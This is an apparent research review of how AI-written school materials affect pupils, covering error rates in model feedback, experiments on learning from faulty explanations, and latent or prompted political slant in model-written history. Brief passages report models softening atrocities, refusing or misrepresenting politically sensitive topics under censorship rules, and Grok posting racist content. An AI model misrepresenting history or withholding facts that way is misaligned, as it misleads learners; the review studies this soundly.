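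The two studies also compared the model with different things, so neither shows whether the authorship of a text or the work of combining sources matters more. An experiment could separate these effects by giving pupils either a single page or several short sources, written in each case by either people or a model, and then testing recall and explanation. The existing results are consistent with the idea that a model's clear writing helps recall, while any ready-made summary discourages deeper work.

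### Similar answers and similar beliefs

Similar wording does not reliably show whether pupils share a belief. A class that reads one handout and then writes without help may produce thirty differently worded essays that all blame the alliances for the First World War, and measures of textual similarity would miss that shared belief.

刘 describes an experiment that asked people for their opinions after researchers had secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favor or oppose social media. The tool changed what people wrote with it, and its effect on their opinions was still detectable in surveys weeks later, including on subjects such as the death penalty. A prompted slant can therefore affect beliefs as well as wording. But a shift in the average opinion doesn't show whether people came to agree more, and these people were writing with the tool, not studying a text.

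The experiments by Doshi and Hauser, Liu and colleagues, Melumad and Yun, and Karell and colleagues did not measure whether beliefs became more alike, and none took place in a school. Research on education mostly measures achievement. *The calculator analogy*, a review, describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge, but notes that long-term studies don't exist yet. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* compares a much newer model, GPT-5.3, with web search. It measures whether students check sources and whether they can apply what they learned to a similar problem.

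Even the effect of model-written material on knowledge is uncertain. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* found three trials, with 359 students, in which a language model generated the learning content. The average effect was 0.99 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.04 to 3.01, which is compatible with anything from serious harm to an implausibly large benefit.

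Without direct evidence, we can at least work out how persuasive a shared page would have to be. Suppose pupils are evenly divided among five explanations of the war, so that two randomly chosen pupils agree 20% of the time. Every class then reads the same page, which favors one explanation, and each pupil independently has a probability f of adopting it because of the page. Two pupils whom the page persuades always agree. Any other pair still agrees 20% of the time, so the overall chance is

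f² + 0.2(1 − f²) = 0.2 + 0.8f²

If f is 8%, the median persuasion rate for China's politics textbooks, agreement rises only from 20% to 20.5%. If f is 24%, the rate for skepticism about markets, agreement rises to about 24.6%. Because f is squared, a page that persuades few pupils barely increases agreement, even if every school in the country uses it.

But those rates come from subjects on which students had probably heard other views from their families or the news. Many fourteen-year-olds have no opinion about the causes of the First World War, and the page may be the only account they read. If 90% of them accepted it, two pupils would agree about 85% of the time. The risk of homogenization is therefore probably greatest for subjects that pupils know little about and study only once, such as the Seattle General Strike, and smaller for the political controversies that people tend to worry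 about.

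## Factual errors and whether learners absorb them

A factual error in a handout does the most damage when nobody notices it. If a page on the First World War dates the assassination at Sarajevo to June 28, 1941, many fourteen-year-olds will notice the swapped digits. If it names Germany instead of Austria-Hungary as the country that declared war on Serbia a month after the assassination, few will suspect anything, because the date is right and Germany did declare war on several countries that summer.

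### Errors that learners notice and errors that they miss

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) draws this distinction in a study of comments that GPT-4 wrote on exam answers. In January 2024, 70 introductory statistics students at the University of Munich took a mock exam on an online platform. The platform gave the model the correct solutions and the grading rules, so it did not have to solve the questions itself. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the ones that seemed wrong. They found errors in 167 comments (7%), using a broad definition that included anything likely to mislead or confuse a beginner.

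Some of these errors were easy to spot. Ten students correctly wrote that households spent 0.3021 euros more on vacations for each extra euro of income, but the model's feedback gave 30 cents as the right answer. A comment about a table of dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fish. Another praised a student for having "coordinated with the disability support services", which had nothing to do with the exam. Comments like these waste time and may worry a student who was unsure of a correct answer, but they probably leave few people with a false idea about statistics.

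Other errors looked like ordinary teaching. In 30 comments, the model described a variable as the number of children in a household, when it recorded only whether there were any. In eight comments, it confused ordinal variables, whose values have an order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose values don't (such as eye color). Herklotz and colleagues worry most about errors like these, because they sound correct and students don't expect false information from a course.

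It can be just as hard for students to notice when feedback marks a wrong answer as correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), another paper on statistics feedback, cites earlier research in which this kind of mistake harmed students because they found it more difficult to detect. Students have little reason to recheck an answer that was marked correct.

Herklotz and colleagues judged for themselves which errors students would notice and did not test whether anyone believed the false explanations. In a survey after the course, 93% of respondents rated the comments useful, but errors that nobody noticed would not have lowered that figure.

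The errors were also concentrated on certain students and questions. About 11% of the comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the comments on correct ones, so the students who most needed a good explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty one. Thirteen of the 38 questions produced no errors, while two produced well over a third of the total. For one of those two, students had to read quartiles from a new table, but the model often used an earlier table instead. Nearly half the class received a comment with this mistake, although the model wrote each comment separately.

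### How often current models get things wrong

Error rates for older models are mostly of historical interest. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, described research from 2024 in which ChatGPT got about a third of algebra and statistics problems wrong. After the researchers' fixes, the error rate in statistics was still 13%. The Munich figure of 7% dates from the same period.

In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, on two standard multiple-choice tests of basic physics. The model got 24% of its answers wrong in mechanics and 43% in electricity and magnetism.

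The format probably matters too, because GPT-5.1 had to read each question from a screenshot and could reply only with a letter, whereas a teacher normally types a request and gets a page of text. Companies have also released much stronger models since. The rates are therefore surely too high for a typical physics handout written today.

Nobody seems to have measured the share of false statements in ordinary handouts from current models, subject by subject, which is what a school would most like to know. The share is presumably very low for facts that thousands of web pages repeat, such as the date of the assassination at Sarajevo, and higher for something like the history of the pupils' own town.

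The distribution of GPT-5.1's mistakes may be more informative than their number. Deutsch and Oca asked the model every question 100 times. In mechanics, it was right every time on 11 of the 20 questions and wrong every time on three, and those three produced 63% of its wrong answers. On two of the three, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. Teachers in different schools who asked either of those two questions would have received the same mistake, and asking again would not have exposed it.

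### Materials that apparently nobody checked

In August 2026, pupils at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, received planners with a map of the United States that labeled their state "Venecky". Salon's *Welcome to Venecky?* (2026) reports that the map also labeled Illinois "Vitoiis" and South Carolina "Sorth Cuanto", and that the planner had a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon. One pupil noticed within a day. After his mother complained, the school warned its teachers and had pupils tear out pages 19 to 36.

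Schanie reports in *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* that parents suspected AI from the start, but the school district did not confirm it. Schanie's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* later reported that the school had designed the planner itself. It was one of only three schools in the district that printed their own. An AI model very likely made the faulty pages, though the best current image generators usually handle labels much better.

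The next month, parents in Houston complained about classwork that included a map with misspelled or invented places, a story whose characters changed names partway through, and a picture of animals that didn't look right. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026), a short radio-station report, attributes the material to AI. It quotes an education writer, Jean Burk, who recommends treating a model's output as a first draft and having the model audit it more than once. The physics results suggest that the model may miss some of the same mistakes each time.

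Both cases suggest that schools sometimes hand out material that no adult has read properly. They are weaker evidence that pupils come to believe false things. A child in Louisville already knows which state she lives in, and pupils can't learn a wrong atomic number from a table they can't read. The invented places in the Houston case are a little more worrying, because a child may not know that they don't exist.

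News reports also give a skewed picture, because parents complain about the mistakes they notice. A false claim in a handout that Germany declared war on Serbia would probably never reach a journalist. But a school that overlooked "Venecky" would presumably have overlooked that claim too.

Unchecked material can also spread through sites where teachers sell worksheets to each other. Altavena (2026), in *We found what looked like AI slop on Teachers Pay Teachers*, reports that one such site decided in October 2026 to ban AI-generated resources after the news site Chalkbeat found apparent examples there. Some sellers object that the restrictions will make it harder for teachers to earn money. The ban also covers AI-generated worksheets that are accurate, and even perfect enforcement would not remove worksheets with errors made by teachers.

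### Three experiments on learning from mistakes

Researchers have deliberately given people faulty explanations to see what they learn. The results look contradictory at first.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook, search the web, and earn a small bonus for reporting problems using a button under every reply. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. People who encountered the errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for people whose chatbot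 made no errors.

In the same year, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues found in *When LLMs Hallucinate* that people could learn even when every piece of feedback contained an error. They had 252 learners work on 12 math problems and randomly assigned each learner to receive accurate feedback from a language model, feedback with errors half the time, feedback with errors every time, or no feedback. They measured learning by asking the same questions before and after. Learners whose feedback was always faulty improved significantly more than those who received none, as did learners whose feedback was always accurate.

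In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people practiced high-school math problems with different kinds of help and then answered similar new questions without any. In the first experiment, a model's explanations helped people more than the correct answers alone, especially if they had tried the problems first. In the second, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, but less than people who saw a correct explanation.

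| Experiment | Errors | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | False facts about the topic | The same chatbot without errors | Far fewer practice problems right |
| Steinbach and colleagues | An error in every piece of feedback | No feedback | More improvement |
| Kumar and colleagues | Wrong arithmetic and final answers | The correct answer alone | More learning |
| Kumar and colleagues | Wrong arithmetic and final answers | A correct explanation | Less learning |

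### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared. Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with an accurate one, while the surprising result from Steinbach and colleagues compares faulty feedback with none. Faulty help can be better than no help and still much worse than correct help. Kumar and colleagues made both comparisons and found this order. Which comparison is relevant depends on what learners would otherwise use. A pupil stuck on her homework in the evening may well have no other help, while a class may already have a sound textbook.

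The kind of error also matters. Suppose a worked solution to 3x + 5 = 20 subtracts 5 from both sides, wrongly gets 14, and then divides by 3. A learner who copies the method will still solve the next equation correctly. But a learner who believes a chatbot's wrong definition of a statistical term has no sound method to copy, and may get every question about that term wrong. History handouts are mostly facts and explanations, so their errors are probably more like those in Li's experiment than like slips in arithmetic.

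The errors were also easier to notice in some experiments than in others. In Steinbach's experiment, learners whose feedback was always faulty were more confused and spent more time on the problems, and people who saw more errors rated the feedback as less accurate. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that noticing the errors made these learners think harder. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), a paper about an AI teaching assistant, accepts that a student who catches a tutor's mistake could learn to think critically from it, but still considers most false feedback undesirable. That seems right for schools, because few materials contain enough errors to make pupils suspicious.

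The group that received errors half the time may be closer to real life, and its improvement was not statistically significant. Perhaps it is harder to learn safely from a source that is often right than from one that is always wrong. But each group had only about 63 people, so this result could also be due to chance. Even a 50% error rate is far higher than that of any handout a school would knowingly use.

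In Steinbach's experiment, learners with more prior knowledge of the subject were better at recognizing faulty feedback. In Li's, performance dropped more when learners with less prior knowledge encountered errors, and the same was true for women. Participants often checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already believed, which doesn't help beginners who have no beliefs about the topic yet. Li suggests that students use chatbots for revision after learning the basics, not for first explanations. Teachers, however, tend to write handouts to introduce a topic.

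People also find errors more easily when asked to look for them. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's physics solutions, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students accepted the wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time. This is very different from Li's figure, but these students had taken or were taking relevant courses, and they knew from the question that a solution might be wrong. They also rejected 21% of the correct solutions. A reader equally suspicious of a text with 199 true statements and one false one would probably catch the false one, but would also reject about 42 true ones.

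Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging the solutions. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 38 volunteers with four questions each, and the less accurate students may have used AI more because they needed more help.

None of the experiments quite measured lasting false beliefs. Li's practice problems measured how people did during a learning session, when the chatbot's wrong reply could still be in front of them. Steinbach and Kumar tested people soon after practice. We don't know how many participants would still have believed a false statement a month later. Li's study was also quasi-experimental, meaning that random assignment did not fully determine who saw the errors, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the large gap.

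These experiments deliberately exposed people to errors to measure their effects, so they don't show whether learning from a model is harmful overall when its errors are rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which Google's LearnLM model tutored pupils in math under the supervision of human tutors. The supervised model helped pupils correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did alone. Because the tutor was chosen at random for each session, the trial is good evidence about immediate learning but not about the effect of using the model for months.

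### When many learners share an error

Even if each learner picks up few false beliefs, it matters whether they all pick up the same one. The average number of false beliefs per learner is roughly

statements read × share that are false × share of errors missed × share of missed errors retained

Suppose a unit of history materials contains 200 factual statements, one of which (0.5%) is false. Suppose also that learners miss 85% of errors, as in Li's experiment, and at the end of the year still believe 40% of the errors they missed. The average learner would then have 200 × 0.005 × 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34 false beliefs from the unit.

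The 40% is an assumption, because none of these experiments followed people long enough to measure it. The 0.5% is also only an illustration. The 85% comes from data, but the data describe adults, and the figure includes any errors they noticed but didn't report. If learners missed only 7.9% of errors, as the engineering students did, the result would fall to about 0.03.

If all the pupils in a country read the same text with one error in it, about 34% of them end up with the same false belief, such as that Germany declared war on Serbia. If they instead read 1,000 independently written texts, each with a different error and the same number of readers, the average pupil still has 0.34 false beliefs, but only about 0.03% of pupils hold any particular one. Among 100,000 pupils, about 34,000 would share the same mistake in the first case and about 34 in the second.

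Handouts that a thousand teachers generate with the same model fall somewhere between these cases. If s is the share of texts that contain a particular error, the share of pupils who come to believe it is

0.34 × s

The share of handouts containing the same false sentence, s, is 1 for the single national text and 0.001 for the independent texts. In Munich, nearly half the students received separately written comments that contained the same mistake about quartiles. If half of all the handouts on the war contained the same false sentence, 17% of pupils would believe it, even if no two handouts were identical.

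The average pupil is equally accurate in all three cases, but a widely shared mistake is harder to correct. If pupils learned from 1,000 independent texts, one who repeats her text's mistake at university will meet many people who never read it, and some of them may know the right answer. If they all learned from one text, about a third of the people she meets will agree with her.

### Errors in published textbooks and how people fix them

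Published materials also contain errors, so AI-written materials should be compared with the textbooks schools actually have. No More Marking, a British company that assesses pupils' writing, argues that a model has to beat textbooks and older tutoring software, which have "zero or close to zero error rates". *Beyond Final Answers* (2025) describes traditional tutoring programs as designed to give completely accurate help. The claim of near-zero error is reasonable for algebra software, where programmers can check each step against a rule, but it understates the errors in textbooks.

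*Texas to spend $8 million to fix errors in controversial Bluebonnet curriculum* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the state is spending over $8 million to correct thousands of errors in the text and images of its own school curriculum. A Colorado district dropped plans to use the same materials days into the school year, partly because of the errors and partly because the content focused on Texas, according to *Colorado school district rejects controversial reading curriculum because of errors, Texas focus* (Schimke, 2026). The number of errors includes trivial ones, so a missing comma would count the same as a wrong date. It also depends on how much material the state checked, so it doesn't give an error rate.

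If a textbook contained one false statement in every 1,000, the assumptions above would give the average learner about 0.07 false beliefs, compared with 0.34 from the model's materials. If the textbook contained one in every 100, the figure would be 0.68, and switching to the model's materials would halve it. Nobody has reliable error rates for both kinds of material, so schools can't yet tell which would leave their learners with fewer false beliefs.

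The way people find errors may favor the shared textbook. Suppose that each reader has a 15% chance of noticing and reporting a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n readers reports it is

1 − 0.85ⁿ

The chance that someone reports an error is 15% for a live chatbot reply that only one pupil sees and about 99% for a handout that a class of thirty reads. With a million readers, a textbook error is almost certain to be reported. But pupils in one class tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. If none of them has heard of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war, thirty pupils are no more likely to report an error about it than one.

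Someone then has to act on the report, and the Texas corrections show that this can be slow and costly. Sentendrey (2026) reports in *Texas Education Agency leader dodges questions about Bluebonnet curriculum mistakes* that an official declined to discuss the errors or the cost of fixing them. Still, the curriculum has a known publisher, and every district that uses it can make the same correction on the same page. Louisville's planner was easier to fix because the pupils were all in one school, which could tell them which pages to remove.

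A correction notice can't give one page number for an error that appears in a thousand generated handouts. A teacher who finds the error can correct her own copy, but the next teacher who asks the model may get it again in different words. The developer could reduce the error for everyone by retraining the model or changing its instructions, but it would first have to learn about the mistake, and retraining is less precise than editing a sentence. Even if the fix worked, handouts that teachers had already saved and shared would still contain the error.

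## Slant in accurate materials

A handout can mislead pupils even if every sentence in it is true. A one-page account of any event leaves out most of what happened, and readers who don't know the rest tend to assume that the page is representative.

Suppose that in 1921 the owners of a cotton mill cut wages by 10% after orders fell. Eight hundred workers went on strike for 19 days. Some of them broke the windows of a foreman's house, and a company guard shot and wounded a striker. The owners then reversed half of the wage cut. The mill closed two years later. A model could summarize this invented strike in a way that favors the workers:

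> The mill's owners cut wages by 10%, so 800 workers walked out. A company guard shot and wounded one of them. After 19 days, the owners gave back half of what they had taken.

It could also favor the owners:

> Orders fell, and the mill reduced wages by 10%. Strikers then shut it down for 19 days and damaged a foreman's house. One man was wounded. Two years later, the mill closed for good.

A fact-checker would pass both versions, but the workers' version leaves out the fall in orders and the broken windows, and the owners' version leaves out the settlement. The word "so" presents the wage cut as the reason for the strike. Mentioning the closure straight after the strike suggests, without stating it, that the strike caused the closure. "One man was wounded" leaves out who shot him.

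A reader can be misled by such a page without reasoning badly. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about who behaved worse, five against the owners and five against the strikers, and each fact against a side multiplies the odds that it behaved worse by 1.5. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the owners behaved worse and learns all ten facts ends at 50%. If a page gives her only four facts, all against the owners, and she doesn't allow for how they were selected, her odds rise to 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 to 1, or about 84%.

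### Latent and prompted slant

Slant is prompted when a teacher asks for it, for example by requesting a page on a strike from a mill worker's point of view, so she knows it is there. It is latent when she asks for a neutral page and gets the workers' version.

A company's instructions to its AI model can also slant teaching materials without teachers or pupils knowing. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) mention in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* that xAI's Grok chatbot posted racist and antisemitic material after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. Those posts were easy to notice, but an instruction to bring up the employer's falling orders whenever a user asks about a strike would be much harder to spot.

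The distinction is less clear when a developer deliberately trains a preference into a model instead of writing it into the instructions. A teacher can't tell from the page whether anyone intended the slant, and intent presumably doesn't change how it affects pupils.

### What slanted summaries do to opinions

Shu and colleagues tested both kinds of slant on a sample of 1,912 American adults that resembled the population. As in Karell and colleagues' test of recall, each person read either Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's account of the Seattle strike and the 1968 student protests, which led to ethnic studies departments. The researchers assigned the versions at random. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher, which is close to what a real teacher might type. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. All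 the summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, people answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
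|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries therefore moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. An effect of 0.14 would put their average reader at about the 56th percentile of Wikipedia readers. It is equivalent to one reader in ten moving by a full point and the rest not moving. This is over half the effect that China's politics textbooks had on trust in officials, which seems a lot for two short texts. But the Chinese students answered their survey after leaving school, whereas these readers answered immediately after reading, and nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted a week.

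The evidence for the default effect is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Shu and colleagues found no significant difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately.

Small groups could explain this. If readers were split equally among the four sets of summaries, and equally by ideology within each set, every comparison within an ideology involved about 160 people on each side. A true effect of 0.14 would then reach significance in each group only about a quarter of the time, and would be missed in all three about 44% of the time. The researchers' Bayesian analysis, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data, moderately favored no effect in each group, but such an analysis can do that when the real effect is just much smaller than the analyst allowed for. The people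 given the default summaries may also have happened to be slightly more liberal, which would create an overall difference that shrinks within each group. The evidence that GPT-4o's latent slant changes opinions is therefore suggestive. The evidence for prompted liberal slant is fairly strong, since those summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points.

Wikipedia is a point of comparison here and can't be assumed to be neutral. If its article on the Seattle strike leaned towards the employers, GPT-4o's default summary could be the fairer text. The questions also had no correct answers, so a more liberal opinion about strikes is a distortion only if the reader reached it through an unfair account.

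Both events were protests by groups on the left, and the model tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. In further checks, Shu and colleagues found that the model's default summaries of anti-union protests and anti-Black riots also had a liberal framing. This suggests that the summaries did not simply favor whoever was protesting. But no one in the experiment read those summaries, so they are evidence only about the text.

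The slanted summaries did not bring the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives closer together. The liberal summaries shifted all three groups by similar amounts, so the average opinion moved but the groups stayed about as far apart as before. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives (−0.17 points), which would push the groups slightly further apart.

### What audits of AI-written history find

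In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much wider range of history. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two short accounts of each. One followed mainstream scholarship, and the other was a known distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. They then asked five small or medium-sized models about every event in 11 formats, from a textbook passage to a social media post. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account or to the distortion.

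When the request was neutral, between 11% and 32% of a model's answers were no closer to the scholarly account than to the false version. Few of these answers endorsed the false version outright. For GPT-4.1-mini, the most common problem was softening or leaving out the worst facts, which occurred in about 55% of these answers, or roughly 6% of all its answers. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". A fact-checker could miss this kind of slant. The textbook format was among the most accurate, which is reassuring for schools, while social media posts and museum labels were among the least accurate.

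When the researchers asked for the distorted version, 81 to 97% of answers failed the same test. A teacher might have a good reason to make such a request, such as giving pupils propaganda to critique, but an education ministry could make the same request to get pupils to believe the propaganda.

The exact rates are uncertain. For GPT-4.1-mini, one judge model counted 8% of the neutral answers as failures and another counted 28%. No historians helped write the accounts, and 84% of the events came from seven countries. Some of the requests were also vague. One was for a museum label about an unnamed industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The intended event was the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, but the model invented a burst dam, which is a bad answer but not a whitewash of Kyshtym.

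Omission is harder to judge when a summary has to be short. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* describes work by the historian Jan Burzlaff, who asked ChatGPT to summarize survivors' testimonies. One summary left out that a mother had cut her own finger to give her dying child drops of blood. Burzlaff argues that AI cannot capture such suffering, but the release doesn't compare ChatGPT's summaries with short summaries written by people, who also have to leave things out. A pupil who reads only that the family "suffered from hunger and thirst" would learn something true but miss much of what the testimony conveys. Chatbots' civics lesson plans, which rarely included multicultural content, may have a similar effect.

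Teachers often want materials that show more than one side of an event, and models can supply them by writing as different people. Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, had GPT-4o retell 197 events from 2000 to 2025, each in the voices of someone directly affected and someone at a distance. After a mine collapse in Afghanistan, for example, a survivor describes losing friends underground, while a government official calls for better oversight. The directly affected characters used more of the language typical of their role (d = 0.47), which Lamia and colleagues treat as a sign of caricature.

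The two accounts seldom contradicted each other. The average contradiction score was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one event scored 0.83. Much of the difference between the voices was therefore in emphasis and tone. The researchers had no accounts by real people for comparison, and a real survivor would surely also sound different from an official. In class, pupils could mistake an invented survivor's account for evidence of what survivors said.

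The way a school sets up a chatbot can also change the slant. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, put five questions from a Polish school textbook to four different set-ups, including ordinary ChatGPT and a program that drew its answers from the textbook itself. One question was whether Alexander of Macedon deserves to be called "the Great". Set-ups based on the textbook sounded more like the textbook, while ChatGPT discussed the criteria for judging more when told to act as an analytical researcher. This is a pilot study with only five questions, but the result is plausible. A model that works from one textbook will probably pass on that textbook's slant, even if the model would otherwise have shown a different one.

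### Explanations that change with the pupil

Some products adjust explanations to each student, so two students in one class can get different slants on the same subject. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested nine models with 27 student characteristics, such as income, religion, disability and national origin. In one task, the model picked from explanations of a subject at several levels of difficulty for, say, a low-income student. In another, the model wrote the explanation itself, and the researchers estimated the text's school grade level from the length of its words and sentences.

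GPT-4o changed both the difficulty and the content of its explanations depending on how the student was labeled. For exchange rates, it gave a low-income student an example about trading apples and oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It suggested that a Hispanic student might have a personal connection to border security, and told a Christian student that plumbing is a way to look after God's resources. The apples example isn't false, but a student who sees only that may come to think that exchange rates have little to do with her.

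Weissburg and colleagues report the most bias for income and disability, and the least for sex and race. Their scores don't show how large the differences were, however, because they standardize the results within each category:

Z = (result for one characteristic − category average) / category standard deviation

If explanations for low-, middle- and high-income students had grade levels of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, the Z values would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Grade levels of 8, 10 and 12 would give the same Z values, although a gap of four school years matters far more than a fifth of one. The bias scores average or subtract these Z values, so they don't show how large the gaps are either, and the examples are better evidence of harm than the rankings.

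The requests also made stereotyping more likely. The researchers asked the model to suit the student's "experience and prior knowledge" but gave it only one label describing the student. A tutoring program with a record of a pupil's last fifty answers has better information. But a program may also infer a pupil's background from a name or a school's location, even if no teacher chose to mention it.

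The evidence that models tailor political slant to the user is weaker. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested whether models favor a user's own country when discussing international conflicts. Stating a nationality often changed the answer, but rarely in a consistent direction. Even for Qwen3.5-397B, the only model with a significant net shift, 21% of answers moved towards the user's country and 9% moved away from it.

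Slanting materials differently for different learners would tend to make beliefs vary more between groups of pupils. A school that worried only about homogenization might count this as a benefit, which is a good reason not to treat variety as the only goal.

### Developers, training data and languages

A latent slant comes from training, so it may depend on who trained the model. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They had each model rate how favorable its own description was, without telling it where the description came from. The requests were ordinary, like "Tell me about Edward Snowden", so the method is closer to schoolwork than a political quiz is.

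American models writing in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar divide on disputes between the United States and China. All five Chinese models leaned towards China, while some of the five American models leaned towards China and others towards the United States.

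Two recent papers disagree about which stage of training produces such preferences. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They described invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and made each model choose which country's actions were more justified. Before the later training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China. Afterwards, its odds of siding with China were about 18 to 1. In six of the seven models, the later training shifted preferences in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region.

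Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, though, and a result of six out of seven could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent also accept that the earlier versions may have had preferences that a forced choice didn't reveal.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that the original training text can slant a model's answers. In a large open collection of Chinese web text, 1.6% of documents had passages that overlapped with articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. They then trained a small open model on more of this material. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers about China's government were more favorable than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

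They also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favorable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time.

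These findings are compatible if a model learns ways of describing a country from that country's media, and later training strengthens or weakens them. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found less bias after instruction training than before it, so later training doesn't always increase bias.

Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders. Models tended to describe a government more favorably in its country's language if the country had less press freedom. Estonia and Iceland, which have both made agreements with AI companies for their schools, are among the 37. Both have a free press, so their pupils are less likely to get a pro-government slant from models than pupils in a country such as Turkmenistan.

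For most school topics, the language of the request may affect slant more than the choice of model. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A simple classifier trained to separate the passages for and against then scored the neutral ones on the same scale, from −1 to +1. The score shows where a model's neutral text lies between its own arguments for the two sides, so the researchers did not have to define the political center.

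Language explained about 7% of the variation in these neutral positions, and the model explained little more than 1%. Each model's pattern across languages was fairly similar to the average pattern of the other models (r = 0.61), so a school can't avoid the effect just by changing supplier. But all the models received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation could have affected them all. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), which also translated its requests, found only marginal differences between languages.

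The wording of the request accounted for 88% of the variation. Two history teachers in one school may therefore get pages with different slants from the same model if they phrase a request differently. This makes it less likely that every class gets the same slant, although a slant that most wordings produce would still reach most classes. Models from different companies also share some slants. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models leaned the same way on eight of 24 political issues.

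### Government rules about what models may write

China has the most explicit rules on slant. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that a 2023 regulation requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the required registration by November 2025.

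Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, compared with under 3% for the others. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that it came from China's censorship rules rather than weaker technology, although the study can't prove this. A pupil who gets a refusal can tell that something is missing, but may not realize it when an answer about internet controls leaves out the blocking of foreign websites.

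The American government, by contrast, demands neutrality from the models it buys. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026) reports that the Trump administration has turned its "unbiased AI principles" into purchasing guidance, which says models should be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, called the draft contract terms unworkable because they relied on vague standards. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes further objections from companies such as Palantir and Nvidia. New contract language with some of the changes the industry wanted took effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance four days later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

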